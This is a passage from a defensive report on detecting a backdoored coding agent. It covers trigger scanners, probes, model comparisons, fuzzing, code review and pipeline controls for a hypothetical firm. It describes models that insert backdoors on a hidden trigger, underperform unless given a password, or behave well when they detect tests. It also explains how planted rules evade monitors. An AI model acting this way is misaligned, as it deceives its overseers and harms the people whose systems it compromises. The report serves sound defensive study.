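The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over the probabilities of the possible next tokens, is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token. The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed, and the candidates with the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

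Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with planted rules. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed reply, and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six resembled Ostrel's agent more closely because they wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six. In four cases it recovered most or all of the original trigger, and in the fifth it found different text that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text it had collected.

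The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in five. It caught five of the six models that carried a rule, which is too small a sample to rule out a detection rate below half. Suppose, for illustration, that one open model in a hundred carries a rule, and that the scanner catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. A clean scan would then lower the probability that a model carries a rule from 1% to about 0.2%, and an alarm would raise it to about 14%.

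The scanner doesn't need to know the rule in advance, but a tester has to decide which changes in behavior count. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the wording of answers in the fixed-reply models and counted security flaws in the others, with different weights for each. A tester would have to run a separate check for every kind of behavior they feared. Microsoft also warns that the scanner has more trouble when a trigger leads to varied output, as it would at Ostrel, where the backdoor has to fit the surrounding code.

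An approximate trigger is often enough to activate the rule, which makes testing easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the rule about half the time, so a tester could have found that rule by trying the vocabulary one token at a time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate a rule, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But how close the trigger must be varies between models, and an attacker who fears false activations has good reason to prefer an exact trigger. The rules most likely to stay inactive for eight months may therefore be the hardest to find this way.

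A test published in September 2026 suggests that the scanner's first step can fail badly. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with the Harry Potter books. They then sampled 512 outputs without giving the model a prompt, and only one was related to the hidden behavior. The scanner's next step looks for patterns that recur across outputs, so it would have had nothing to find. By contrast, in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

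The Harry Potter trigger, unlike Microsoft's, was a theme, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorize. It appeared in about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's models, and Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510. Ostrel's trigger is a fixed string, which makes it easier for the scanner to find. But an attacker doesn't have to poison half of the examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only rules planted by fine-tuning. Nobody knows how well a model would memorize a trigger from a few hundred web pages among billions.

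Even a tester who knew what the rule did might not find the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues report trying to work backward from a known harmful action to the circumstances that cause it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings like Ostrel's. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its trigger, but the tester would need to be able to retrain the model.

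### Catching the moment of activation

A probe monitors the model while it works and raises an alarm when its internal state resembles the start of bad behavior. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a simple probe, a researcher collects pairs of safe and unsafe texts, which don't have to involve the trigger, and subtracts one average from the other:

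w = mean(h | unsafe) − mean(h | safe)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. The score of a new prompt is w · h, which is high when its activations point in the unsafe direction.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes of this kind on the *Sleeper Agents* models and reported an AUROC above 99%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

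The same recipe did much worse on a coding model with 3 billion parameters and a similar rule. Its best AUROC was 57%, against 52% for the unaltered model. But the rule barely worked. When the trigger was present, the altered model wrote insecure code in 48% of tests, compared with 42% for the unaltered model. A probe can't detect a change that hardly happens, so this result is weak evidence about whether probes work on small models.

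Even a very high AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a company would get. Suppose Ostrel sets the alarm so that 1% of checks on clean prompts set it off. With ten tasks a day for 180 days and one check per task, there would be 18 false alarms, which an engineer could easily investigate. With a check at each of 30 steps in every task, there would be 540, or three a day, and people would soon start to ignore them. An AUROC of 99% also doesn't guarantee that this setting catches the attack. In the worst case, the highest-scoring 1% of clean prompts would score higher than every triggered one, and the alarm would miss every trigger.

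Detecting an activation is a different task from finding a trigger. In the probe experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger and put it in the prompts. If Ostrel ran a probe in January, nothing would have activated the rule, so the probe would probably show nothing unusual. That result would not be evidence that the agent was clean. On 15 September, the probe might stop the session after the agent read the message and before it merged the backdoor. The scanner could find the rule in January, but if it missed it, it would give no protection in September.

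Live monitoring may also be harder with agents than with models that answer single prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites tests in which the Watch the Weights monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%. But on Boisvert and colleagues' agents, the same method also flagged nearly every harmless task.

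### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a method of their own, which starts with a clean public model. They train this model to imitate the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. The resulting copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text, but it can't learn a rule that ordinary text never activates. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations over all layers l:

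s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x, copy) − hₗ(x, suspect)‖

A high score means that prompt x makes the suspect do something the copy never learned. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them everyday requests. On the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above normal, although such questions don't activate the rule. A tester who saw this would know to look for the trigger in prompts about Harry Potter. But the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a real audit.

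The method works best when ordinary prompts are close in meaning to the trigger, which they can't be if the trigger is a string of random characters. Two of the suspect models complied with harmful requests that ended in an obscure string. The comparison showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not recover the string. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find arbitrary triggers from ordinary text.

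The difference becomes large when the trigger itself is present. For a model with a fixed-string trigger, prompts containing the string scored about 15 standard deviations above normal. Ostrel could therefore score every new commit message before the agent reads it. Nobody has tested this, and false alarms could be a serious problem because commit messages are full of numbers. When the team scored the 512 sampled outputs, a meaningless number ranked first, the one relevant output second, and a line of arithmetic third.

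Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to escape detection, and found that hiding the rule weakened it. In the best-hidden version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the rule worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the rule. That may be too optimistic for Ostrel, whose agent reads the message repeatedly, so even a rule this weak would probably activate at least once. This version also activated falsely 2% of the time, which would be a bigger problem for the attacker. The team tried this with only one rule. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

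If the suspect model is a modified version of an open model, a tester can compare it with the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five hidden rules in a model with 4 billion parameters and tried several such comparisons, each of which produces a ranked list of words that should indicate what the modification taught the model. For example, one rule made the model bring up whales, so "whale" should be near the top of the list. The best method, which compared the two models' weights, ranked a word describing the hidden behavior in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

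The team already knew which words to look for, and stresses that its score is not a detector. A rule that inserts a backdoor into login code may have no telltale word, or only words such as "password" that would also fit an honest coding model. To check for such false alarms, the team trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the rule that switched off refusals, the comparison flagged the control too. Another method searched for the trigger itself and ranked it first or second in some models, but just as high in the controls. A tester would still have to check whether each candidate changed the model's behavior.

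No comparison caught every rule the team had tried to hide. Some versions barely changed the model's activations or output on ordinary text but showed up in the weights, while others did the reverse. A tester should therefore use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activations or output. But if Ostrel's copy is supposed to be identical to the original, checking that the files match is enough.

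### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that carry out a hidden rule. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few simpler features chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. A researcher can see which features become active when the trigger appears, then switch them off to check whether the behavior stops.

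Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues did this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) with two English-French models from the Gaperon family. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers that make the models continue an English text in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, single features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but many of them did not control the behavior. Switching off a set of features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, reduced the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Features in the attention components detected the trigger equally well, but switching them off hardly changed anything.

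An auditor who finds a feature that responds to the trigger therefore can't assume that removing the feature will remove the rule, though the feature might still serve as an alarm. For Ostrel, replacing the model would be safer than trying to repair it.

Antoun and colleagues also approximated an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, by training some autoencoders on text that didn't contain it. These autoencoders still found features that could switch the language, but the team concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behavior required examples with the trigger. Even in this test, the researchers chose and scored the features using triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have.

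### Replaying the training data

Banerjee suggests that a model's developer, who has the training data that customers lack, run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. If the data contains a trigger, the developer may discover both the rule and what activates it. The developer would have to try only the strings in that dataset, rather than every possible string.

Banerjee acknowledges that this would take a lot of computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token takes about two. Just reading the pretraining data again would take about a third as much computing as pretraining did. The model would also have to respond to what it read, which would take more. And because an agent can't add a backdoor unless it has some code to change, the developer would need to place pieces of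 the data inside realistic coding tasks.

The rule might not activate every time the trigger appears, but poisoned data usually contains the trigger more than once. If 250 documents contained it and each had an independent 1% chance of activating the rule, a full replay would have a 92% chance of activating it at least once. The developer would then have to spot one or a few bad responses among billions. Banerjee accepts that the developer may need to know what kind of behavior to look for, but thinks this may be manageable because only a few kinds are truly dangerous.

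The replay is useful only if the stored data is the data the model learned from. An attacker inside the company could delete the poisoned examples after training, so Banerjee wants tamper-proof records of the data but admits they are hard to achieve. The method also misses triggers in altered open models, the route to a rule like Ostrel's that has the most evidence. The original developer's data would not contain a trigger that someone else added later, and the attacker is unlikely to publish the data used to add it.

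Even a complete replay might miss some rules. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data that matched the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. The data didn't need to pair the trigger with the bad behavior, because the model inferred the connection from its earlier training. An arbitrary string would be harder to plant this way, because the model would have nothing from which to infer the connection.

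### Who can run these methods

| Method | What it requires | Could it find Ostrel's rule in January? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | Yes, if the model memorized the string |
| Activation probe | Access to activations while the agent works | No, the trigger has to arrive first |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights and a clean model, preferably a related one | Unlikely for an arbitrary string |
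| Comparison with the original | Both sets of weights | Perhaps, as clues that need checking |
| Sparse autoencoder | The weights and, so far, triggered examples | Unlikely |
| Training-data replay | The finished model and a complete record of its training data | Yes, if the data contains the string and the rule activates |

If Ostrel uses an open-weight model, it could run most of these checks itself or hire someone to. The computing is affordable, since all of Haselhorst and colleagues' experiments together took tens of hours on graphics processors. If Ostrel rents a closed model, it can't run any of the checks because it lacks the weights and activations. It can only ask which checks the developer has run, and on which version. A clean result for one version is weak evidence about a later one. The developer also has to make sure that nobody replaces the model after testing. To guard against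 this, Banerjee recommends signed records of how the model was trained and regular checks that the weights in use match a reference copy.

None of these methods finds a rule in the agent's memory, skills or instruction files if the tester examines only the weights. Matsuoka notes that a chat template, a file that comes with the model and arranges the conversation before it reaches the model, can also alter the prompt without changing the weights. Ostrel therefore has to inspect these files separately and test the complete agent with the same harness and saved notes that it uses for real work.

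Recent models also more often show signs of detecting tests. This matters little if the tester never uses the trigger, because the agent would behave well anyway. It matters more when a scanner checks a candidate trigger. Microsoft's scanner counts a candidate as a trigger only if it changes the model's output, so it could miss a real trigger, because a model that detected an artificial test might behave normally.

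Methods that examine activations may be less vulnerable to this. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. Those questions stood out in its activations by almost 13 standard deviations before it answered any. But the model's developers had trained it to underperform, so it didn't have to recognize a test.

A tester with a candidate string should therefore make the trial look like ordinary work. At Ostrel, the tester would put the string in a commit message in an isolated copy of the payroll repository, ask the agent to fix a login error, and repeat the task many times with and without the string.

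## Would checks on the code catch the inserted backdoor?

If nobody finds the hidden rule in January, Ostrel's next chance to catch the problem is the commit of 15 September, which fixes the login error but also lets in anyone who knows a secret input. Checks on the code work the same way whether a hidden rule, a prompt injection or a dishonest employee produced the change, so Ostrel can use them without knowing whether its agent has a hidden rule.

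| Check | What it examines | What it could notice in Ostrel's commit |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Results for inputs that someone chose in advance | Nothing, unless a test happens to try the secret input |
| Static analysis | The text of the code, compared with known bad patterns | A fixed password, if a rule covers that pattern |
| Fuzzing | The program's behavior on many generated inputs | An input that makes the login code do something unusual |
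| Human review | The change, and what the reviewer knows about its purpose | Lines that the login repair doesn't need |
| AI review | The change and whatever other code the reviewing model reads | The same lines, if the model recognizes their effect |

### Regression tests

A regression test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Ostrel's tests confirm that correct passwords work and that a few wrong ones fail, but none includes the secret input.

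Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, measured how often agents write code that passes every test but is still insecure. They used real bug reports from open-source projects to test three harnesses (Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-Agent and OpenHands), each with four models (Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4). The models date from 2025 and are now old. Even without an attack, between 4.3% and 6.0% of the successful repairs in Mini-SWE-Agent contained a security weakness, depending on the model.

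The team then added a harmful suggestion to each bug report, worded as ordinary advice from a developer. They used only bugs that the same model and agent had already fixed without the suggestion. When following the suggestion would expose sensitive information, repairs by GPT-5 mini in OpenHands still passed all the tests in 81.5% of cases. Half of those repairs contained the flaw, so the attack succeeded in 40.7% of these cases.

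The same combination never produced a passing repair with the intended flaw when the suggestion called for an unsafe database query or for running user input as code. Peng and colleagues think that agents accept the information leak more readily because extra logging looks helpful. A login backdoor is more blatant than extra logging, so we can infer little from the 40.7% about how often an agent would write one. But the figure shows that a lot of insecure code passed the projects' tests. The exact rates are uncertain because Qwen3-Coder, one of the four models tested, also judged which repairs were vulnerable.

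Watching the agent work may not help either. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues put the harmful suggestion at the start of a session but filled in the agent's later steps from a clean run, so that only the final repair was new. With Kimi K2, the information leak still appeared in 47.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% when the agent worked normally. A monitor that checked the files the agent opened and the commands it ran would have found nothing wrong, so someone has to inspect the code itself.

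More tests would help if they covered the right inputs, but agents now write many of the tests too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests on real Python projects. The agents declared each request done once their own tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. These mistakes were unintentional, and an agent acting on a hidden rule would be even less likely to write a test that exposed its backdoor.

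### Static analysis

Static analysis tools search code for patterns of known flaws without running it. They are fast enough to check every commit, and they do find problems in agents' work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that one such tool, Semgrep, flagged at least one new issue in 104 of 675 pull requests, or 15.4%. The most common issue was an inefficient text-matching pattern that an attacker could use to make a program hang. This kind of flaw is typically an accident, and it has a form that a tool can recognize.

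A deliberate backdoor may not have a recognizable form. For example, an extra comparison in a login function looks much like the legitimate comparisons around it. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, with its standard security rules on 21 pull requests that each contained a known flaw. CodeQL found none of the flaws and raised one serious alarm about something else. Some of the flaws were missing checks, which leave no line of code for a rule to match. With only 21 cases, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 13%.

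Stringer, a tool designed to find backdoors, did somewhat better. It searches programs for suspicious fixed text, such as a built-in password. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 17 programs with backdoors, and it found four. It also raised 44 times as many false alarms as the paper's own tool, Rosa, which runs the program instead of reading it.

### Fuzzing the old and new versions

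Fuzzing tests a program on large numbers of generated inputs. A modern fuzzer alters existing inputs at random, runs the program on the results, and keeps any that reach new code to alter again. Fuzzers used to get stuck when the code compared an input with a fixed secret, but newer ones can split the comparison into single bytes. A four-byte secret has about 4.3 billion possible values, but guessing it one byte at a time takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

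Most fuzzers report only crashes and similar errors, and a well-made backdoor causes none. Lily, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues present in *Not In My Git Yard*, looks for unusual system calls instead. System calls are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A run's profile is the set of system call types that occur during that run.

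To check a change, Lily first runs the new version of the program on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing. The resulting profiles count as normal. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. Whenever an input produces a profile outside the normal set, Lily runs the old version on the same input. For an input x, with N as the set of normal profiles, it raises an alarm only if

P_new(x) ∉ N and P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x)

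The behavior must therefore be atypical of the new version and absent from the old one. Lily takes its normal profiles from the new version because a legitimate change often adds system calls to ordinary runs, and those calls then count as normal.

Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with the doctored vsFTPd release. The fuzzer eventually tries a username containing ":)", which activates the backdoor and reaches code that no earlier input had reached. The server then opens a network connection and starts a shell, a combination of system calls that none of the saved inputs produced. The previous release doesn't produce this combination when given the same username, so Lily raises an alarm. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily traces the unusual calls to seven of those lines in one file.

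The full evaluation covered 13 open-source programs, each with one backdoor. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks and ten were synthetic. The team ran Lily 20 times on every change.

| Changes | Safe | Backdoored | Runs that detected the backdoor | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 432 | 13 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

Both conditions are needed to keep the false alarm rates this low. When the team flagged all atypical behavior, 14% of runs on safe commits raised an alarm, and when they flagged all new behavior, 10% did. Releases caused more false alarms than commits because each one bundles many changes, but 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two releases of a sound library.

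### How many alarms would be real?

Backdoors are so rare that even a very accurate check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one commit in 10,000 contains a backdoor. Lily would raise about 0.9 true alarms in those 10,000 commits, because it detects 90% of backdoors. It would also raise about 20 false ones, or 0.2% of the other 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

If Ostrel makes ten commits a day, 20 false alarms in 10,000 commits would mean only about one every seven weeks. Lily's reports on releases averaged no more than 12 lines for any program, so an engineer could check each alarm quickly. By comparison, Kokkonis and colleagues cite a machine-learning method that looks for unusual behavior by contributors and had a false alarm rate of about 11%. At that rate, Ostrel would get more than one false alarm a day.

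Running Lily again after each alarm should help. Only seven of the 432 safe commits ever caused a false alarm, and only in 17 of their 140 runs, so most false alarms would probably not recur. Real backdoors set off the alarm far more consistently. On these figures, about a fifth of the alarms that recurred would be real. But Ostrel would still have to check the alarms that didn't recur, because Lily sometimes missed even the benchmark's backdoors.

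The 90% detection rate is probably too optimistic for a company like Ostrel. Lily found all 13 backdoors at least once, so they were all in code that the fuzzer could reach. For 337 real commits that changed code in 12 of the projects, fuzzing covered only about 32% of the relevant lines on average. If a backdoor were equally likely to be in any relevant line, Lily would detect about 0.32 × 0.90, or 29%, of them. Kokkonis and colleagues blame most of the shortfall on old harnesses, the code that feeds generated inputs to the program. With modern harnesses, coverage was usually close to complete. Ostrel would have to write a harness that submits logins to its payroll software, and keep it up to date.

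Lily also depends on the backdoor causing an unusual combination of system calls. Opening a remote shell does this in most programs, but Ostrel's backdoor only has to make a login succeed, after which the intruder can read payroll records as a customer would. If the saved inputs include successful logins, the intruder's run may have a normal profile. Lily did detect a built-in password in sudo, a program that runs commands with another user's permissions, in all 20 commit runs. However, a successful login in sudo starts a new program, which makes it easy to distinguish from a failed one. A subtle flaw, such as a weakened permission check or a password reset that doesn't end old sessions, might never produce an unusual profile.

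### A backdoor that is already in the code

Lily compares a new version with the one before it, so a backdoor that Ostrel merged before adopting Lily would already be in the old version. Rosa is the better tool in that case. It fuzzes a single version of a program, first briefly to collect representative inputs and then for much longer. For each new input, it finds a similar one in the collection and compares the system calls the program makes on each. In the sudo example, two wrong passwords should have the same effect, so something is wrong if one of them runs the user's command.

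Rosa found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark, taking an hour and a half on average, and left an expert about seven suspicious behaviors to check for each program. This is too slow and laborious for every commit, but acceptable for an occasional audit. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest auditing a project once with Rosa, then using Lily for each later change. Ostrel could also use Rosa if it discovered a hidden rule in its agent and had to search eight months of merged work. Like Lily, Rosa relies on system calls, so it also has difficulty detecting a backdoor that only makes a login succeed when it should fail.

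### Human review

A reviewer who knows what a change is for can check whether each line is necessary, which no fuzzer can do. This kind of review suits Ostrel's case well, because the engineer asked for one repair and the commit contains more than that. The PHP developers and the student in the AISI test caught real attacks by examining code, although slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor.

However, many changes never get such a reading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that occurred. When people took part, they often steered the agent instead of judging the code.

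People describe their own habits more favorably. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most started with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, but reported largely similar checks for both. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers trusted generated code too much, skipped critical review, and rated it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. A reviewer can distrust AI-written code in general and still approve with little scrutiny the work of a particular agent that has been right 140 times, which is roughly what happens at Ostrel.

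*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. None of these studies planted backdoors in an agent's work and counted how many the reviewers found, so we don't know how likely an attentive engineer would be to catch Ostrel's backdoor.

The growing volume of code makes careful reading harder every month. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Chen and colleagues quote figures that put monthly commits across GitHub at 1.4 billion in April 2026 and 2.9 billion in August. If Ostrel's agent produced 100 commits a day and an engineer spent ten minutes reading each, the reading would take almost 17 hours a day. Lily also needs ten minutes per commit, but Ostrel can rent more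 computers to review commits in parallel.

### AI review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. Some evidence on ordinary bugs supports this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than people working alone. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist, and people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

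Deliberate flaws are a harder test. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, most of them Python web software. They wrote a working exploit for each attack and kept only attacks that passed the project's own tests. They then had six combinations of reviewing tool and model review the changes, and counted an attack as caught only if the reviewer identified its harmful effect.

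When a single pull request contained the whole attack, detection rates ranged from 42% for Alibaba's OpenCodeReview with a small DeepSeek model to 79% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Every combination of reviewer and model did worse when the harmful code arrived together with genuine work, as it does in Ostrel's login repair. Current reviewers may catch more, because all the models tested are weaker than the best available in December 2026, and the stronger of the two models tested in Claude Code did better. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything could score well.

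One of the missed attacks is close to Ostrel's situation. It weakened a feature that remembers trusted browsers, so that a stolen cookie would keep working after the user changed the password. The AI reviewer found both relevant changes and described them correctly, but it classified them as a deliberate tradeoff between security and convenience and reported no problem. A person could make the same mistake, but an Ostrel engineer would at least know that nobody had asked for the tradeoff.

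An AI reviewer can also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues gave CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, 31 pull requests with known flaws. It blocked 24 of them but identified the real flaw in only 16. In seven cases the evidence was outside the files the pull request changed, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws. If an engineer fixes what the reviewer complained about and merges the rest, the block only delays the backdoor.

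The team's own reviewer, PRGuard, first proposes a specific flaw and then checks it against code from the rest of the project. Using a DeepSeek model, it blocked 22 of the same 31 pull requests and identified 22 flaws. These results may be somewhat inflated because 12 of the 31 cases came from an earlier search that used PRGuard, though with a different model. Most of the flaws began as ordinary mistakes in real projects, so they may be easier or harder to find than flaws an attacker designed.

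In a larger test that also measured false alarms, Chen and colleagues found that PRGuard with the DeepSeek model blocked 49 of 63 flawed pull requests (78%) and 4 of 50 sound ones (8%). If it also blocked 8% of sound ordinary commits, 10,000 commits would produce about 800 false alarms, compared with Lily's 20, and roughly one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The false alarm rate for ordinary commits is probably lower, because the 50 sound pull requests were corrected versions of flawed code and dealt with sensitive matters. However, an AI reviewer can notice a weakened permission check that causes no unusual system call, so Ostrel could use one on the login and payment code and run Lily on everything.

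### Does a reviewer share the author's blind spots?

Many companies would use the same model to write and review code. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether this affects the review. Each of ten models reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of work by all ten, without being told who had written them. Half were correct and half contained an accidental mistake. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty work but only 37% to 52% of the other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty work and 75% of the others'.

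For the GPT models, much of this apparent blind spot is leniency, because they were more willing to approve code like their own whether it was right or wrong. They rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct work, compared with 45% to 61% of the other models' correct work. A different model wasn't much of a safeguard either. Cuadron and Gupta scored each reviewer by adding the share of faulty work it rejected to the share of correct work it accepted and subtracting one, so that guessing scores zero and a perfect reviewer scores one. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, scored 0.15.

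Other results on self-review are more favorable. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognized 70 of 89 vulnerable programs they had written themselves (79%). The models were asked specifically about security, which probably made the task easier. Every program was also vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review had opposite outcomes for two models on ordinary programming problems. Codex with GPT-5.5 had room to improve its drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 had little to add, perhaps because it had already spent more than twice as long as Codex on each task.

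*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on planted errors, which are closer to a deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

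The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Together they found 56.7%, but they would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent. The experiment is small, only a third of the material was code, and Song had to exclude some unreliable records. It still suggests that a company shouldn't estimate two reviewers' combined miss rate by multiplying their individual rates.

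Ostrel faces a further risk that none of these experiments tested. If the reviewer runs on the same altered model as the agent, it has the same hidden rule, and it might approve the backdoor or even suggest one when it reads the trigger message in the commit history. A reviewer that runs on another developer's model would not have a rule that somebody added to one open model, but both developers could have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

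Ostrel can reduce this risk by keeping commit messages away from the reviewer. The agent that writes the code sometimes needs the history, but a reviewer can do a lot with the code and the engineer's original request. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same without that request. Ostrel should still include it, because without it the reviewer can't tell that a login repair doesn't need a second way to log in.

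## Which controls in the delivery pipeline would stop or expose it?

Most controls in the delivery pipeline limit who can change the code, how the company builds it and how fast customers receive it, and they leave records for investigators. Unlike checks on the code, these controls don't depend on recognizing the backdoor. Each control can break one or more of the six conditions: a hidden rule exists (I), it lasts (D), a trigger reaches the agent (T), the agent has authority (A), a valuable target is within its reach (W), and nobody limits the harm (U). We follow Ostrel's login repair of 15 September through the whole pipeline to see what each control would have done.

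### Before the agent starts work

An agent can act only through the credentials it holds. A narrow credential allows a few operations on one repository, and a short-lived one expires soon after the task. To repair the login error, Ostrel's agent needs to read the repository and push a proposed change to a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version. It doesn't need to merge, release or read the company's other secrets.

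In the September attack, the agent merges the backdoor with the permission it received in June, and the pipeline then releases the new version as usual. The agent doesn't use the release system credential that Ostrel gave it in July. Withdrawing that credential would close other routes, such as releasing a file that was never in the repository, but only withdrawing the June permission would have kept the agent from carrying out this attack on its own.

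Short-lived credentials mainly limit the damage from theft. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could let an attacker compromise an automated workflow and steal credentials with a single untrusted GitHub issue. Stolen credentials can stay useful for weeks. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread through software packages and code repositories. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* (2026) reports that the attackers misused one contributor's account against a Microsoft package on 19 May and again on 5 June. Either nobody had replaced the credential in those 17 days, or the worm had stolen a new one. A one-hour expiry would have ruled out the first explanation. But expiry would not stop Ostrel's agent, which misuses a valid credential during the task the credential was issued for.

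Ostrel also has to control what the agent loads. Red Hat (2026) warns that plug-ins for Claude Code run outside any sandbox and with all the user's permissions. Someone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever its repository contains at that moment, so one malicious commit can reach everyone who installs it afterward.

Some marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plug-in. A reviewer approves one commit, and the marketplace lists that commit's hash so that agents install exactly that code. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plug-in's repository could substitute other code without the user doing anything.

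The missing check is one line that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents but Microsoft had not fixed Copilot. Google didn't plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR sells its own marketplace, so it has an interest in making others look unsafe, but the two vendors' fixes support its finding. AIR also points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent does the installing. Ostrel would have to install the fixed version of its agent or compare the hashes itself.

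Pinning a plug-in breaks condition I for a rule that arrives in a swapped plug-in, provided the agent checks the pin. It does not stop a rule in the model's weights or one that the reviewer missed in the approved version.

### Approval by two people

Ostrel could protect its main branch so that nobody, including the agent, can merge a change alone. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard for protecting software against tampering on its way to the customer. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025).

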